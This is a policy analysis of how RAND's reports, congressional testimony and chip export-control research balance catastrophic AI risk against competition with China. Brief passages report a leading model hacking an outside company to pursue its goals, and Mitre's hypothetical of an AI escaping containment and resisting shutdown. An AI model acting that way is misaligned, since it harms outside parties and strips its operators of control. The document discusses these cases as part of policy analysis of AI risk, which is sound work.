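# Catastrophic AI risk and US–China competition in RAND's policy recommendations

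## RAND, catastrophic AI risk and competition with China: the background

RAND is a nonprofit research organization based in Santa Monica, California, that does much of its work for the US government. Since 2022 its analysts have written about two worries over advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The first is that AI could cause a catastrophe by helping someone build a biological weapon, setting off a war between great powers, or escaping its operators' control. The second is that China could overtake the United States in a technology that brings wealth and military power. RAND authors often raise both worries in the same document and then recommend policies, such as limits on selling AI chips to China, without saying how much each worry counts toward the recommendation.

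### The organization and its AI centers

RAND began in 1946 as a research project for the US Army Air Forces and became an independent nonprofit in 1948. Its name is short for "research and development". RAND says it is best known for its early contributions to computing and AI, and for helping American leaders develop theories of nuclear deterrence during the Cold War.

RAND works with the government largely through four federally funded research and development centers, which are independent bodies that do studies for a government sponsor. According to RAND, the Department of Homeland Security sponsors one of them and the Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War) sponsors three: one for the Army, one for the Air Force, and one for the Secretary's office, the Joint Staff, the Navy and other defense bodies. Some of RAND's work is classified, though most is free to read.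 Washington Technology's *2025 Top 100* (2025), a ranking of federal contractors, lists RAND with about $263 million in federal contract revenue, of which $171 million, or 65%, came from defense.

A separate division, Global and Emerging Risks, does most of RAND's work on AI catastrophe. It also studies biotechnology, climate and rivalry between major powers. Matan Chorev, a former State Department policy planner, took charge of the division in March 2026 (RAND, *Matan Chorev Appointed Vice President and Director*, 2026). His predecessor, Jim Mitre, had become RAND's chief research officer in January (RAND, 2026).

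Inside the division, the Technology and Security Policy Center did much of the early AI work. Its founding director, Jeff Alstott, came from the White House, where his posts included Assistant Director for Technology Competition and Risks. A conference biography, SCAI's *Jeff ALSTOTT* (2025), describes the center's subject in nearly the same words, so the center covered both competition and risk from the start. On October 1, 2025, it merged with RAND's Meselson Center, which worked on biological threats, to form the Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST). RAND says CAST's subjects now include the security of AI systems, the use of computing power as a policy tool, and the danger that AI will help people make pathogens. Sella Nevo still directed CAST in July 2026, but the center's current staff page, RAND's *Staff*, names Steph Guerra as director.

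The Center for the Geopolitics of AGI looks further ahead, to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economically and militarily relevant tasks. According to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, the center's researchers write strategy papers, build mathematical models and have run hundreds of simulated crises for officials, executives and academics. In July 2026, RAND listed Joel Predd as the center's director.

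### Who pays for the AGI work

RAND has more than 380 clients, grantmakers and donors, according to its *How We're Funded*. Government clients usually ask for particular studies. RAND turns to philanthropy to fund research on questions that seem too big, complex or new for a client to commission, including those about AGI.

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), which uses game theory to model two countries racing toward AGI, gives the clearest statement of who the donors are. The Center for the Geopolitics of AGI started the project and paid for it from operating income and gifts. The named donors are Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Longview, Founders Pledge, Ergo Impact, DALHAP Investments and the Swedish foundation Charlottes och Fredriks Stiftelse. The paper also includes RAND's standard assurance that donors and grantors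 have no influence over research findings or recommendations.

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is a funder that concentrates on global catastrophic risks, with money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Its grant records list a gift of $10.5 million to RAND "at the discretion of" RAND's president, Jason Matheny, who divided it among a technology policy training program, RAND's graduate school, a research fund on emerging technology and a new center for China studies. Open Philanthropy filed the whole gift, including the money for the China center, under its work on potential risks from advanced AI. Matheny gave a further $6 million to the Technology and Security Policy Center, according to Open Philanthropy. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation* (2025) records a third gift, of $2.5 million in May 2025, which also went partly to China studies.

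RAND's assurance covers its findings and recommendations but not its choice of questions. RAND says elsewhere that requests from clients and grantmakers largely drive its research topics. A funder devoted to catastrophic risk can therefore increase the amount of research on that subject without influencing the findings or recommendations. Anyone who suspects that funding biases RAND's work should probably consider both the philanthropists, who have reason to want AI's dangers taken seriously, and the defense agencies that provide most of RAND's federal revenue, which have reason to want the United States ahead of its rivals.

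### Jason Matheny

Matheny became RAND's president and chief executive in July 2022, and RAND's *Leadership* (July 2026 version) still lists him in that role. He came to RAND straight from the White House, where he was in charge of technology and national security policy and worked at both the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Security Council. Earlier, he was founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and ran the agency that develops advanced technology for US intelligence, according to the *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023) on file with Congress.

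Matheny had also worked on existential risks, or threats to humanity's survival, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which criticizes using the race with China as a guide to policy, cites WIRED's reporting that he was in the small group whose work led to the October 2022 controls on chip exports to China. He had therefore worked on both concerns before he reached RAND, and both were among his stated priorities when he arrived. RAND's *'The Future Could Be Brilliant'* (2022) lists making democracies more competitive first, preventing technological disaster second, and repairing the place of facts in American politics third.

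### Whose views these are

Matheny (2023) wrote in a footnote to his Senate testimony, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, that the opinions were his alone and did not represent those of RAND or the sponsors of its research. According to a second footnote, testimony is not a research publication, the category to which RAND applies its formal quality review.

Research reports carry a narrower disclaimer, that they do not necessarily reflect the opinions of RAND's clients and sponsors, and they do go through review. An economist at RAND and a professor at Northwestern University reviewed the report by Abraham and colleagues. A reviewer who finds a report sound may still disagree with its conclusions.

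RAND says that it does not advocate specific policies, but it also promises leaders "sharp recommendations". These statements are consistent only if the recommendations belong to the people who sign them. Those people assess the dangers of AI differently, so a view on AI can seldom be accurately attributed to RAND as a whole. Abraham and colleagues count instability that escalates to great-power conflict among the risks of AGI. According to a RAND newsletter, Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak examined six ways in which AI might lead to war and concluded that none was likely to trigger a major war directly.

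### What the policies act on

Catastrophic AI risk, as used here, is the risk of very large harm through misuse, loss of control or war between great powers. Misuse requires a person with bad intentions, whereas loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop it. Nevo gave an example close to each in July 2026, reporting in RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026) that AI models were getting closer to being able to synthesize pathogens on their own, and that a leading model had that same week hacked an outside company to achieve its goals. The hack shows a system choosing harmful means without needing instructions to do so, but it falls short of full loss of control because nothing in Nevo's account suggests that the operators could not shut the model down.

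Governments can try to control advanced AI through compute, model weights and export controls. Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models, and specialized chips supply most of it. Training produces model weights, the learned numbers that encode what a model can do. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying to train it. Export controls require a government license before anyone sends listed goods or technology abroad. A government can count chips at a border, but weights are a computer file that a thief can copy without taking any hardware.

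### Two ways of framing the problem

The competition framing presents AI policy mainly as a contest in which the United States must stay ahead of China. It assumes a first-mover advantage, meaning that a country gains extra benefits by reaching AGI before its rival. Abraham and colleagues write that these might include, for example, influence over technical standards, access to new markets, strategic leverage and military advantage. If the advantage is that large, the United States has reason to move quickly and to keep secret anything that would help China catch up.

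The catastrophic-risk framing treats AI policy mainly as a way to prevent disasters that would harm every country. An engineered pathogen, for example, would cross borders no matter which country's model helped design it. On this view, it makes sense to hold back a model until tests show that it is safe and to let outsiders inspect the work. It also makes sense to seek agreements with China, because American precautions do little good if a Chinese laboratory causes the accident.

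Reducing catastrophic risk and competing with China can conflict in ordinary decisions. An extra month of testing is a precaution against catastrophe, but it also loses a month in the competition. To confirm that a laboratory is keeping to an agreed limit, an inspector from the rival country may need to see what the laboratory's security staff are employed to keep secret. Abraham and colleagues assume part of this conflict in their model, because they define a country that accelerates as one that gives less priority to reducing risk. That assumption would not hold for a developer who found a way to make systems both safer and more capable.

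One can partly agree with both views. In *Who'll win AI race?*, Sweet (2026) reports the economist Jason Furman's opinion that being first will probably matter only in some areas, while the risk of AI going rogue will be a shared problem. If Furman is right, the case for speed is weaker wherever coming second does little harm, but the case for cooperation is unchanged.

Other critics doubt that there is a race to AGI at all. Transformer points out that China's AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive plan for AI, does not mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. The evidence is mixed, since the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have said they want to build AGI. Transformer also argues that talk of a race damages cooperation. It reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai said the new US AI plan, which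 opens by declaring a race for global dominance, had made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. One remark is thin evidence of an effect on Chinese policy, but it describes a plausible way for talk of a race to undercut efforts to reduce AI risk. Transformer, one of the sharper critics of RAND's AGI work, discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, which also funds that work.

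### The removal test

When an author gives two reasons for a policy, the recommendation may not depend on both. A simple test is to remove each reason in turn and ask whether the recommendation still stands.

Removing competition means dropping the aim of staying ahead of China, while still assuming that China has its laboratories and army and that someone there might misuse AI or cause an accident. Removing catastrophe means supposing that AI brings wealth and military power but no risk of disaster. A policy is a shared recommendation if it would still be justified with either concern removed.

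Suppose Congress funds a laboratory to study why AI systems disregard instructions and how to prevent it. This policy would be worthwhile even if only one of the two concerns, catastrophic risk or competition with China, were real. A powerful system that disregards instructions could do enormous harm whether or not the US is competing with China. Even if AI posed no catastrophic risk, an army could not rely on a system that ignores orders, and a company would struggle to sell one.

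Congress could let a company skip safety testing whenever its next model would outperform the best Chinese one. This waiver would be sensible enough if AI posed no catastrophic risk, since it would save time. But without competition with China, nobody would have a reason to propose it, and the fear of catastrophe would be an argument against it. The policy therefore fails as a response to catastrophic risk, even if its sponsors describe it as a safety measure.

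The test does not determine whether a policy is wise. An inspection treaty with China might be a good idea and still fail, because someone concerned only with competition would never recommend it. The test also does not account for the scale of a policy. A government worried about disaster might give the hypothetical laboratory twenty times the budget that a government worried only about unreliable weapons would.

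The hardest case is the argument that the United States should stay ahead so that it can be careful, because a country with a comfortable lead has time to stop and test. On that reasoning, fear of catastrophe could justify the race by itself, but only if the leader would actually stop. If it would use a year's lead to gain a second year, the recommendation rests on competition. Readers can't tell which is true from the wording of a recommendation, because it depends on how governments and companies behave once they are ahead.

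## What RAND's leaders told Congress

Jason Matheny testified to Congress about AI three times in 2023, before the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee on March 8, the cybersecurity subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee on April 19, and the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee on June 22. Jim Mitre, then head of RAND's Global and Emerging Risks division, testified to the same Armed Services subcommittee on March 25, 2025. Both men submitted short written statements. Matheny reused whole paragraphs from one statement to the next, so his changes are easy to spot, and several of them shift how much weight he gives catastrophic risk relative to competition with China.

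A written statement is good evidence of what a witness wanted a particular committee to hear, but weaker evidence of what the witness privately thought most important, because the committee chooses the subject and its staff talk to witnesses beforehand. In the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the record of its March hearing, chairman Gary Peters says that staff from both parties interview every witness. His opening remarks paired the dangers of AI with the Chinese government's push to lead in it. According to a Senate Armed Services Committee transcript, Senator Joe Manchin opened an April hearing by saying that the panel would hear about private-sector AI that might benefit the Department of Defense.

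### Three lists of recommendations

Matheny said in all three statements that the United States leads the world in AI. In March and April he added that this might change, because China's national strategy aims to make the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. He also said that China and Russia were both pursuing military AI. In June he kept the first half of the sentence but replaced the rest with a warning that AI systems have security and safety vulnerabilities and that a major accident in the United States "could dissolve our lead". He did not mention China or Russia in the June statement.

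Matheny's recommendations also changed. In March, he proposed eight actions for national security organizations. His April statement, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), has four sets of actions for the Department of Defense, and his June statement, *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), has five for the federal government.

| Recommendation | Senate Homeland Security, March 2023 | Senate Armed Services, April 2023 | House Science, June 2023 |
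|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on AI chips | No | Yes, and on chip-making equipment | No |
| Tracking or reporting of compute | Consider tracking where AI hardware goes and its uses | Companies report large clusters, training runs and models | As in April, with a different compute threshold |
| Customer screening by cloud providers and AI developers | No | In Defense Department contracts | In federal contracts |
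| Protection of AI models against theft | No | In Defense Department contracts | In federal contracts |
| Research on controls built into chips | No | Yes | Yes |
| Research on testing AI before release | No | Yes | Yes |
| Research on AI that keeps to a set of values | No | No | Yes |
| Risk assessments before training | No | No | Yes |
| Safety requirements for federal AI | In purchases and development | No | Safety tests before US AI efforts deploy a model |
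| Technical standards | International standards that put privacy, security and safety first | No | Resources for NIST and a full part in international standards |
| A regulatory framework for AI | Consider one | No | No |
| More intelligence on foreign AI | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI in cyber defense planning | Yes | Yes | No |
| Short-term government posts for AI experts | Yes | Yes | No |
| More spending on biosecurity | Yes | No | No |

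The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. In customer screening, a company checks who its clients are before serving them, as banks do.

Much of the variation reflects the committees' responsibilities. For example, Matheny recommended more spending on biosecurity only in March, to the committee that oversees homeland security. He left it off the April list, but in a video overview of the April testimony, also titled *Artificial Intelligence*, Matheny (2023) said that what kept him up at night was the use of AI to develop cyber and biological weapons for which no reliable defenses existed. An omission from one of these lists is therefore weak evidence of what he believed.

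The June list goes furthest on safety research. Matheny asked for ambitious projects on testing AI systems before release and designing them to follow a set of values in all situations. He also suggested prize competitions, because the government pays only for results and small businesses can enter without writing a grant application. The March list has more on civil liberties, including privacy-preserving methods and watermarks to identify machine-generated text. Neither recurs in the later statements.

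### Export controls in April but not in June

In April, Matheny recommended "strong export controls" on leading-edge AI chips to keep advanced AI away from "bad actors". He listed customer screening and protection against theft as measures for the same purpose. In the video, he said that if someone did develop such weapons with AI, they would most likely use a model stolen from the United States or built with American technology, including American chips.

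On that reasoning, someone with no interest in beating China would still support keeping chips from anyone likely to build such weapons. Matheny's exception for harmless uses also suggests a concern with misuse. He wanted the government to license those uses where it could slow the chips down remotely if necessary. A government that wanted only to hold back Chinese industry would have little reason to grant such licenses, because harmless uses also strengthen an economy. Still, Matheny never specified who the bad actors were, and he had just described China's ambition to lead in AI. His wording fits a policy against misuse better than one against a competitor, but it is consistent with both.

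Mitre gave the competitive reason two years later. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's official hearing record, *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities* (2025), he approves of policymakers' attention to protecting the US lead through export controls and AI security. (The record has "expert controls", almost certainly a transcription error.) Matheny had presented chip controls as a way to keep dangerous capabilities from people who would misuse them, whereas Mitre presented them as a way to stay ahead. Both arguments support the same policy today, but they would support different policies if China fell far behind or if the main danger came from a country that was not a competitor.

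Matheny's written statement to the House Science Committee leaves out export controls, although he carried over the neighboring items on reporting, screening and theft almost word for word. He most likely omitted them because the committee oversees NIST and much of the government's civilian research, and has little to do with export licenses. He kept the proposal for controls built into chips, but as a way to prevent the development of large models that lacked safeguards, a purpose unrelated to China.

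### The reporting thresholds

In both April and June, Matheny proposed requiring companies to report their largest AI projects to the government. The requirement would cover building or distributing a computing cluster of more than 1,000 AI chips, a very large training run, or a trained model with more than 100 billion parameters (weights). He offered these figures as examples. In April he suggested imposing the requirement through the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense. In June he did not name a law.

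The threshold for a training run was 10²⁷ "bit operations" in April and 10²⁶ "operations" in June. It looks as if Matheny made the limit ten times stricter in two months, but the units differ. An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. A computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, or binary digits, and AI developers have commonly used 16. Matheny did not define a bit operation, but the natural reading is that one counts the operations and multiplies by the bits in each number:

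bit operations = operations × bits per number

A training run of 10²⁶ operations on 16-bit numbers therefore comes to 1.6 × 10²⁷ bit operations. The June threshold was 1.6 times as high as the April one for a developer using 16-bit numbers, and 20% lower for one using 8-bit numbers. Most of the apparent drop comes from the change of unit.

Matheny did not explain why he switched units. The April unit resembles the one in the October 2022 export controls, which rated chips by multiplying their speed by the length of the numbers they processed, so it suited a statement that also recommended export controls. Plain operations have a practical advantage for a reporting rule, because a developer who moved from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers would halve its count of bit operations without doing any less training, but its count of plain operations would not change. Plain operations are also easier to estimate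 from a model's size and the amount of training data. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 also used 10²⁶ operations, though this does not prove that Matheny's testimony was the reason.

The thresholds would cover different projects. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what a leading chip of 2023 could sustain, a cluster of 1,000 would need nearly eight years to reach 10²⁶ operations. Under the chip threshold, the government would therefore learn about companies long before they could attempt a training run of reportable size, but many companies whose work posed no unusual danger would also have to report. The parameter threshold is similarly broad. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and would have required a report because of its size alone, although training it took about a three-hundredth of the June compute threshold.

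Size is also an imperfect guide to danger. Developers can train a small model on more data or with better methods and get abilities that once required a much larger one. A fixed threshold will therefore miss a growing number of dangerous models as methods improve.

Reporting would let officials know whom to question or inspect, but it would not by itself make any model safer, because a company could file its report and carry on. That information would be useful to a government worried about catastrophe. A government worried only about China could use reports on the distribution of clusters to see where American chips were going, but it would have less reason to demand details of an American company's own training run, particularly if the paperwork slowed the company down.

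### The argument that safety helps a country lead

In June, Matheny argued that safety rules can help a country compete. He wrote that government standards and testing make products safer, that consumers trust safer products and buy more of them, and that the country whose companies have earned this trust then leads the market. He said this had happened in the early American aviation, automotive and pharmaceutical industries. He contrasted them with nuclear power, where accidents set back public acceptance in the United States. He added that many AI companies were asking for oversight partly because it was "good for business".

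If he is right, safety and competition conflict much less than they seem to. A month of testing might cause some delay but win customers who would otherwise have stayed away. Both concerns would then be reasons to recommend safety testing.

Matheny cited no evidence for the historical comparisons, and they fit his argument unevenly. Aviation fits fairly well, because Congress introduced federal licensing of pilots and aircraft in 1926, when commercial flying was still a small business, and people in the industry had asked for it. Medicines also roughly fit, since Congress began requiring evidence of safety before sale in 1938, after a toxic medicine had killed more than 100 people, and the American industry became the world leader later. Cars do not fit, because American manufacturers dominated world production for decades before Congress passed the first major federal vehicle safety law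 in 1966, so that law cannot explain their lead.

Nuclear power is also a complicated precedent. Orders for new American reactors had collapsed before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected. The accident made a recovery harder. Critics of nuclear regulation would say that safety rules also drove up costs, so someone who wanted AI companies to move faster could use the industry as a warning against regulation.

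Even where the history supports Matheny, consumer trust rewards safety only if buyers can tell which product is safer. Most cannot inspect an AI model, just as patients cannot test a medicine. The argument is strongest here, because a government test could give buyers that information.

For market trust to encourage safety, the buyer also has to be the person at risk. Airline passengers have an obvious interest in aircraft safety, but a company that rents an AI model to write software has no such interest in whether a stranger can use the same model to design a pathogen. It may even prefer a model with fewer safeguards if the safeguards sometimes block legitimate work. Catastrophic misuse would mostly harm people who had never bought anything from the developer, so market trust gives the developer little reason to protect them.

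Matheny's nuclear comparison partly answers this objection. People living near a reactor can turn against nuclear power even if they don't buy its electricity, and public anger after an AI disaster could likewise close companies whose own customers were content. The threat of a backlash gives the whole industry a reason to prevent disasters, but it gives each company a weaker reason, because a careful company would still suffer from a careless competitor's accident. Common rules help with this problem, but only inside the United States. If a Chinese system caused an accident, American customers might still lose confidence in AI.

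Customers learn which companies to trust over years, from many small failures. They can't compare companies' records on a kind of disaster that has never happened. If reaching AGI first brought a lasting advantage, a company could also win before its competitor's better reputation mattered. A military buyer may accept more risk than a consumer would, especially if it believes an enemy is about to get the same system.

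The argument is strongest for ordinary reliability, where customers suffer from failures and can switch to another supplier. It gives little support to the risk assessments before training that Matheny added in June, because customers cannot reward precautions taken before a product exists. Those assessments are better justified by the danger a model might pose before anyone sells it, since a thief could copy it or it could act against its developers' intentions during testing. A government that did not fear catastrophe would probably not include them in its policy.

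Matheny supported precautions but not a general halt. At the April hearing, Senator Mike Rounds asked about an open letter calling for a pause in the most advanced AI development, issued by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology. All three witnesses, including Matheny, said that a pause would be neither practicable nor militarily advisable, according to Defense Daily's *SASC Cybersecurity Panel Witnesses Push Back Against Suggestion of Pause*. The military objection, unlike the practical one, necessarily depends on having a rival that would keep developing advanced AI.

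### The five hard national security problems

RAND started its initiative on the geopolitics of AGI in December 2023, after all three of Matheny's statements, none of which mentions AGI. In February 2025, Mitre and his colleague Joel Predd published a paper on five problems that AGI would create for national security, and Mitre based his testimony on it the next month. He did not claim to know when AGI would arrive. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, he and Predd argue that governments should treat AGI as a credible possibility, because a government that assumed otherwise would have no ideas ready if it came.

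Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, began by asking what the US government would do if, within a few years, a leading AI company announced that its next model could instantly do the work of a million programmers, all as good as the top 1% of the profession. Such programmers can find weaknesses in software as well as write it, so a sudden supply of them could upset the balance between attack and defense in cyberspace. The company would also have this ability before the government had decided who should be allowed to use it.

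The first problem is that AGI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon", a capability that gives its owner a decisive military advantage. Mitre's example was a cyberattack so effective that the victim could not retaliate in kind, which would create a large first-mover advantage. He added that the prospect of such a weapon could speed up the race and that the weapon might spread to others.

The second is a systemic shift in power, which could happen without any single decisive weapon. AGI might change whether armies can hide from sensors, whether a few precise weapons beat many cheap ones, and whether decisions should be made centrally or by units in the field. Mitre cited the political scientist Michael Horowitz's history of military innovation for the view that adopting a technology well has mattered more than inventing it first. That weakens the case for racing to AGI, because a country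 that came second but reorganized its armed forces faster could end up stronger, unless the first country had already gained a decisive advantage from a new weapon.

The third problem is nonexperts with dangerous weapons. Mitre said AGI could act as a "malicious mentor" that takes an amateur through the steps of making malware or a weapon of mass destruction. He acknowledged that building such a weapon takes materials, equipment and skill as well as knowledge. But he thought progress in related fields was lowering those barriers, and that AI agents might carry out some of the tasks themselves.

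The fourth problem is an AI system that acts as an independent power. Mitre asked senators to imagine one that was good enough at programming to escape the computers meant to contain it and operate across the internet. Its goals might differ from those of the people who built it. In the extreme case, which he called loss of control, the system would have a reason to resist being turned off, because it could not achieve its goals once off.

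The fifth problem, instability, could arise before AGI exists. If leaders believed that a rival would soon gain a decisive advantage, they might attack first or begin an arms buildup, even if the rival's project was going to fail. Mitre compared this with the nuclear arms race and warned that seeking superiority might cause a war instead of deterring one.

In this list, competition is both a reason to pursue AGI and a source of danger. The United States has cause to fear that China will get a wonder weapon first or adapt its armed forces faster, but trying to prevent either could create the instability that Mitre warned about. Mitre made this point more generally in a June 2025 talk. He stressed that progress on one problem might undermine progress on others, according to SMA's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary from the defense research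 program that hosted him. For instance, a government might restrict powerful models to a few approved users so that amateurs could not build weapons with them. This would also slow the models' spread through the economy and the armed forces, leaving the country less ready for a systemic shift.

### Mitre's advice to the senators

In his written statement, Mitre suggested only that the five problems could serve as a rubric for judging how well the next National Defense Strategy prepared for AGI. Unlike Matheny, he did not list policies. He gave his practical advice in answer to questions, and his answers are in the Senate Armed Services Committee record.

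Rounds, by then the subcommittee's chairman, told Mitre that the United States could not slow down because its competitors would outpace it, and asked how to continue without losing sight of the dangers. Mitre "wholeheartedly" agreed that the country should stay at the forefront. He said officials should understand the current technology, which private companies were developing largely outside the government's view. They should also look for military uses, including possible routes to a wonder weapon, and let military operators experiment with the systems. Finally, they should plan for emergencies, including a loss of control and a technological surprise that put China ahead.

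Under the third task, the same planners would prepare for both a catastrophe and Chinese success. A government should have a plan for either event, but the two plans could conflict. After a loss of control, officials might want to shut down similar systems until they understood the cause. If they believed that China had just moved ahead, they would be under pressure to keep those systems running. Mitre did not tell the senators which plan should take priority if both emergencies happened together.

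His advice to seek a wonder weapon is also hard to reconcile with his warning about instability. A defender of the advice could say that the Pentagon has to know what such a weapon would look like to protect against one. That justifies research and experiments, but a foreign government watching them might be unable to tell whether they were defensive.

Senator Jacky Rosen asked how to write safeguards that would not stifle innovation. Mitre supported testing what new models could do, including whether they could help a nonexpert design a transmissible and lethal biological weapon. He deferred to the government on whether it should regulate if the tests found such a danger. For military systems, he raised the possibility of "kill switches" and of cutting a misbehaving model off from some applications. Matheny had gone further in 2023, when he proposed reporting requirements and asked Congress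 to ensure that US AI efforts included risk assessments before training.

Rounds had opened the hearing by calling for partners who moved at "breakneck speed", and coverage the next day also emphasized weapons. The Washington Times (2025) began its article with Mitre's warning about wonder weapons, a competitive danger, and didn't mention loss of control, which would threaten every country, until several paragraphs later. Mitre had put wonder weapons first in his own remarks.

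Neither Mitre nor Matheny recommended talks or agreements with China in any of the four written statements. Matheny came closest in June, when he asked for NIST to participate fully in international AI standards work, including that of an International Organization for Standardization committee to which China also belongs. The congressional committees they addressed are not responsible for negotiating with Beijing, which may explain the omission. Even so, Mitre advised senators on how to stay ahead in a race that he told them could end in war.

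## RAND's case for controlling AI chips

When Matheny asked senators for strong export controls in April 2023, he had little room to explain how they would work. Lennart Heim, who was leading RAND's research on compute in early 2025, explained the reasoning in several papers and commentaries, some written with colleagues. The argument starts from the fact that anyone can copy an algorithm for almost nothing, while a leading AI chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, comes from one of a handful of factories and needs a building with a large supply of electricity.

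A government that restricts AI chips hopes that a rival country will train fewer or smaller models and serve fewer users, and that fewer groups anywhere will be able to build a dangerous system. The argument from competition depends only on the first result, while the argument from catastrophic risk depends on the second. Each result depends on a series of causal steps, some of which researchers have measured well and others hardly at all.

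### From chips to capabilities

Few companies can make AI chips. Nvidia designs most of the ones AI developers buy. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all of the most advanced, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. Two South Korean companies and one American company dominate high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that sits beside the processor. A few governments acting together can therefore restrict the whole supply.

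Chips are harder to count after they leave the factory. Epoch AI, a research organization that measures trends in AI, estimates that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, though its data cover only five chipmakers. Estimates of smuggled chips are much less certain. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million "H100-equivalents" into China by the end of 2025. (One unit is the computing power of an H100, an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022.)

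The number of operations in a training run is the number of chips, times the operations each chip completes per second, times the length of the run in seconds. A developer with a tenth of the chips must therefore train for ten times as long, settle for a smaller run or find a more efficient method. But Epoch AI found in May 2026 that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to the leading laboratories, so a country with far fewer chips than the United States could still match one American company's training run by concentrating its chips on one project.

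A model also needs compute for every answer it gives. A shortage of chips therefore limits how many people can use a country's models and how many AI agents its companies can run. Better software raises these limits but does not remove them.

Any claim that the controls have slowed China is an inference, because nobody can observe how China would have done without them. Chinese laboratories lack compute partly because they have less money, so some of the gap would exist even without controls. Analysts at Brookings, a Washington research institution, point out that Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025.

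The last step in the argument, that fewer chips would mean fewer dangerous AI systems, is mostly an assumption. It holds only as long as dangerous capabilities require a lot of compute.

### The AI Diffusion Framework

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a worldwide licensing rule that the Trump administration later withdrew. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (Heim, 2025) explained the rule as an attempt to use compute as leverage, so that any country or company that wanted American chips would have to accept American terms.

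The rule divided the world into three tiers. The first contained the United States and 18 allies and partners, which could buy chips with few restrictions. The second contained most of the world. Each country in it could import roughly 50,000 H100-equivalents through 2027, and companies could exceed that limit if they met security conditions. The third contained China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes, which could buy almost none. A cloud company from a first-tier country could get a general authorization to build data centers abroad, but it had to keep at least 75% of its AI compute in first-tier countries and could put no more than 7% in any one second-tier country.

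The framework also required licenses to export the unpublished weights of the most advanced models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In June 2023, Matheny had suggested the same threshold for reporting. The framework exempted published weights, which anyone can download, so a license would achieve little. But the exemption also left misuse of open models outside the rule.

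Heim wrote that the framework tried to keep the United States and its partners ahead, manage security risks and spread AI's benefits, aims he called "seemingly competing". Individual provisions serve these aims differently. Security conditions for data centers make theft harder for both rivals and terrorists. The 75% rule is harder to justify on safety grounds. A model trained in Poland, which was in the middle tier, would be no more likely to escape its operators' control than the same model trained in Texas. The rule makes sense mainly as a way to keep the industry, and the influence that comes with it, in the United States and its closest partner countries.

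Leverage also weakens when buyers have alternatives. Harithas (2025), at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), suggested that middle-tier countries might together build a "Third Way", a set of AI technologies that would not rival American ones but would be good enough to give these countries some independence from Washington.

### DeepSeek and the case for total compute

The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained a model comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4 for only $5.6 million. Many people concluded that chip controls had failed. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) went further and argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress, because its engineers were learning to get more out of limited computing power.

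Ashley Lin and Heim replied a week later, in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), that the controls had not kept advanced chips from DeepSeek. The company had bought 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the rules existed. It said it had trained the new model on H800s, which Nvidia designed to comply with the first rules but which matched the performance of the banned H100. The Commerce Department noticed the mistake within a month but took another eleven months to correct it. Lin and Heim wrote that if the department had acted faster, DeepSeek would have had to use the H20, whose computational performance was 6.7 times worse.

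They also put the $5.6 million in context. Better algorithms had halved the compute needed for a given result about every eight months for twelve years, a total reduction of roughly 262,000 times. Hardware performance per dollar had doubled every two years. Together, these trends divide the cost of a fixed capability by about four each year, so a cheap copy of a model from early 2023 was roughly what one should have expected by the end of 2024.

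Lin and Heim answered the charge that scarcity breeds efficiency by arguing that American companies work on efficiency too, and can apply each discovery to many more chips. If a shortage of compute produced better research, they argued, poorly equipped startups would be leading the field. This reply is strong against the view that controls help China overall, but weaker against the more modest claim that scarcity pushes Chinese engineers toward methods that recover part of what they lose to the controls. Lin and Heim accepted that scarcity may encourage such innovations, but said that it also limits the experiments needed to find and exploit them.

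RAND's best evidence comes from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who named the embargo on high-end chips as the company's main constraint. But the argument that controls need more time, and would work if officials closed the gaps, is hard to test because supporters can always treat a Chinese success as evidence of another leak. Some leaks have been large. Heim later estimated, in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), that Huawei had used a proxy company to get about 3 million chip dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) from TSMC, enough to equal a million H100s. If the controls work only with much better enforcement than they have ever had, they deserve less credit than their design suggests.

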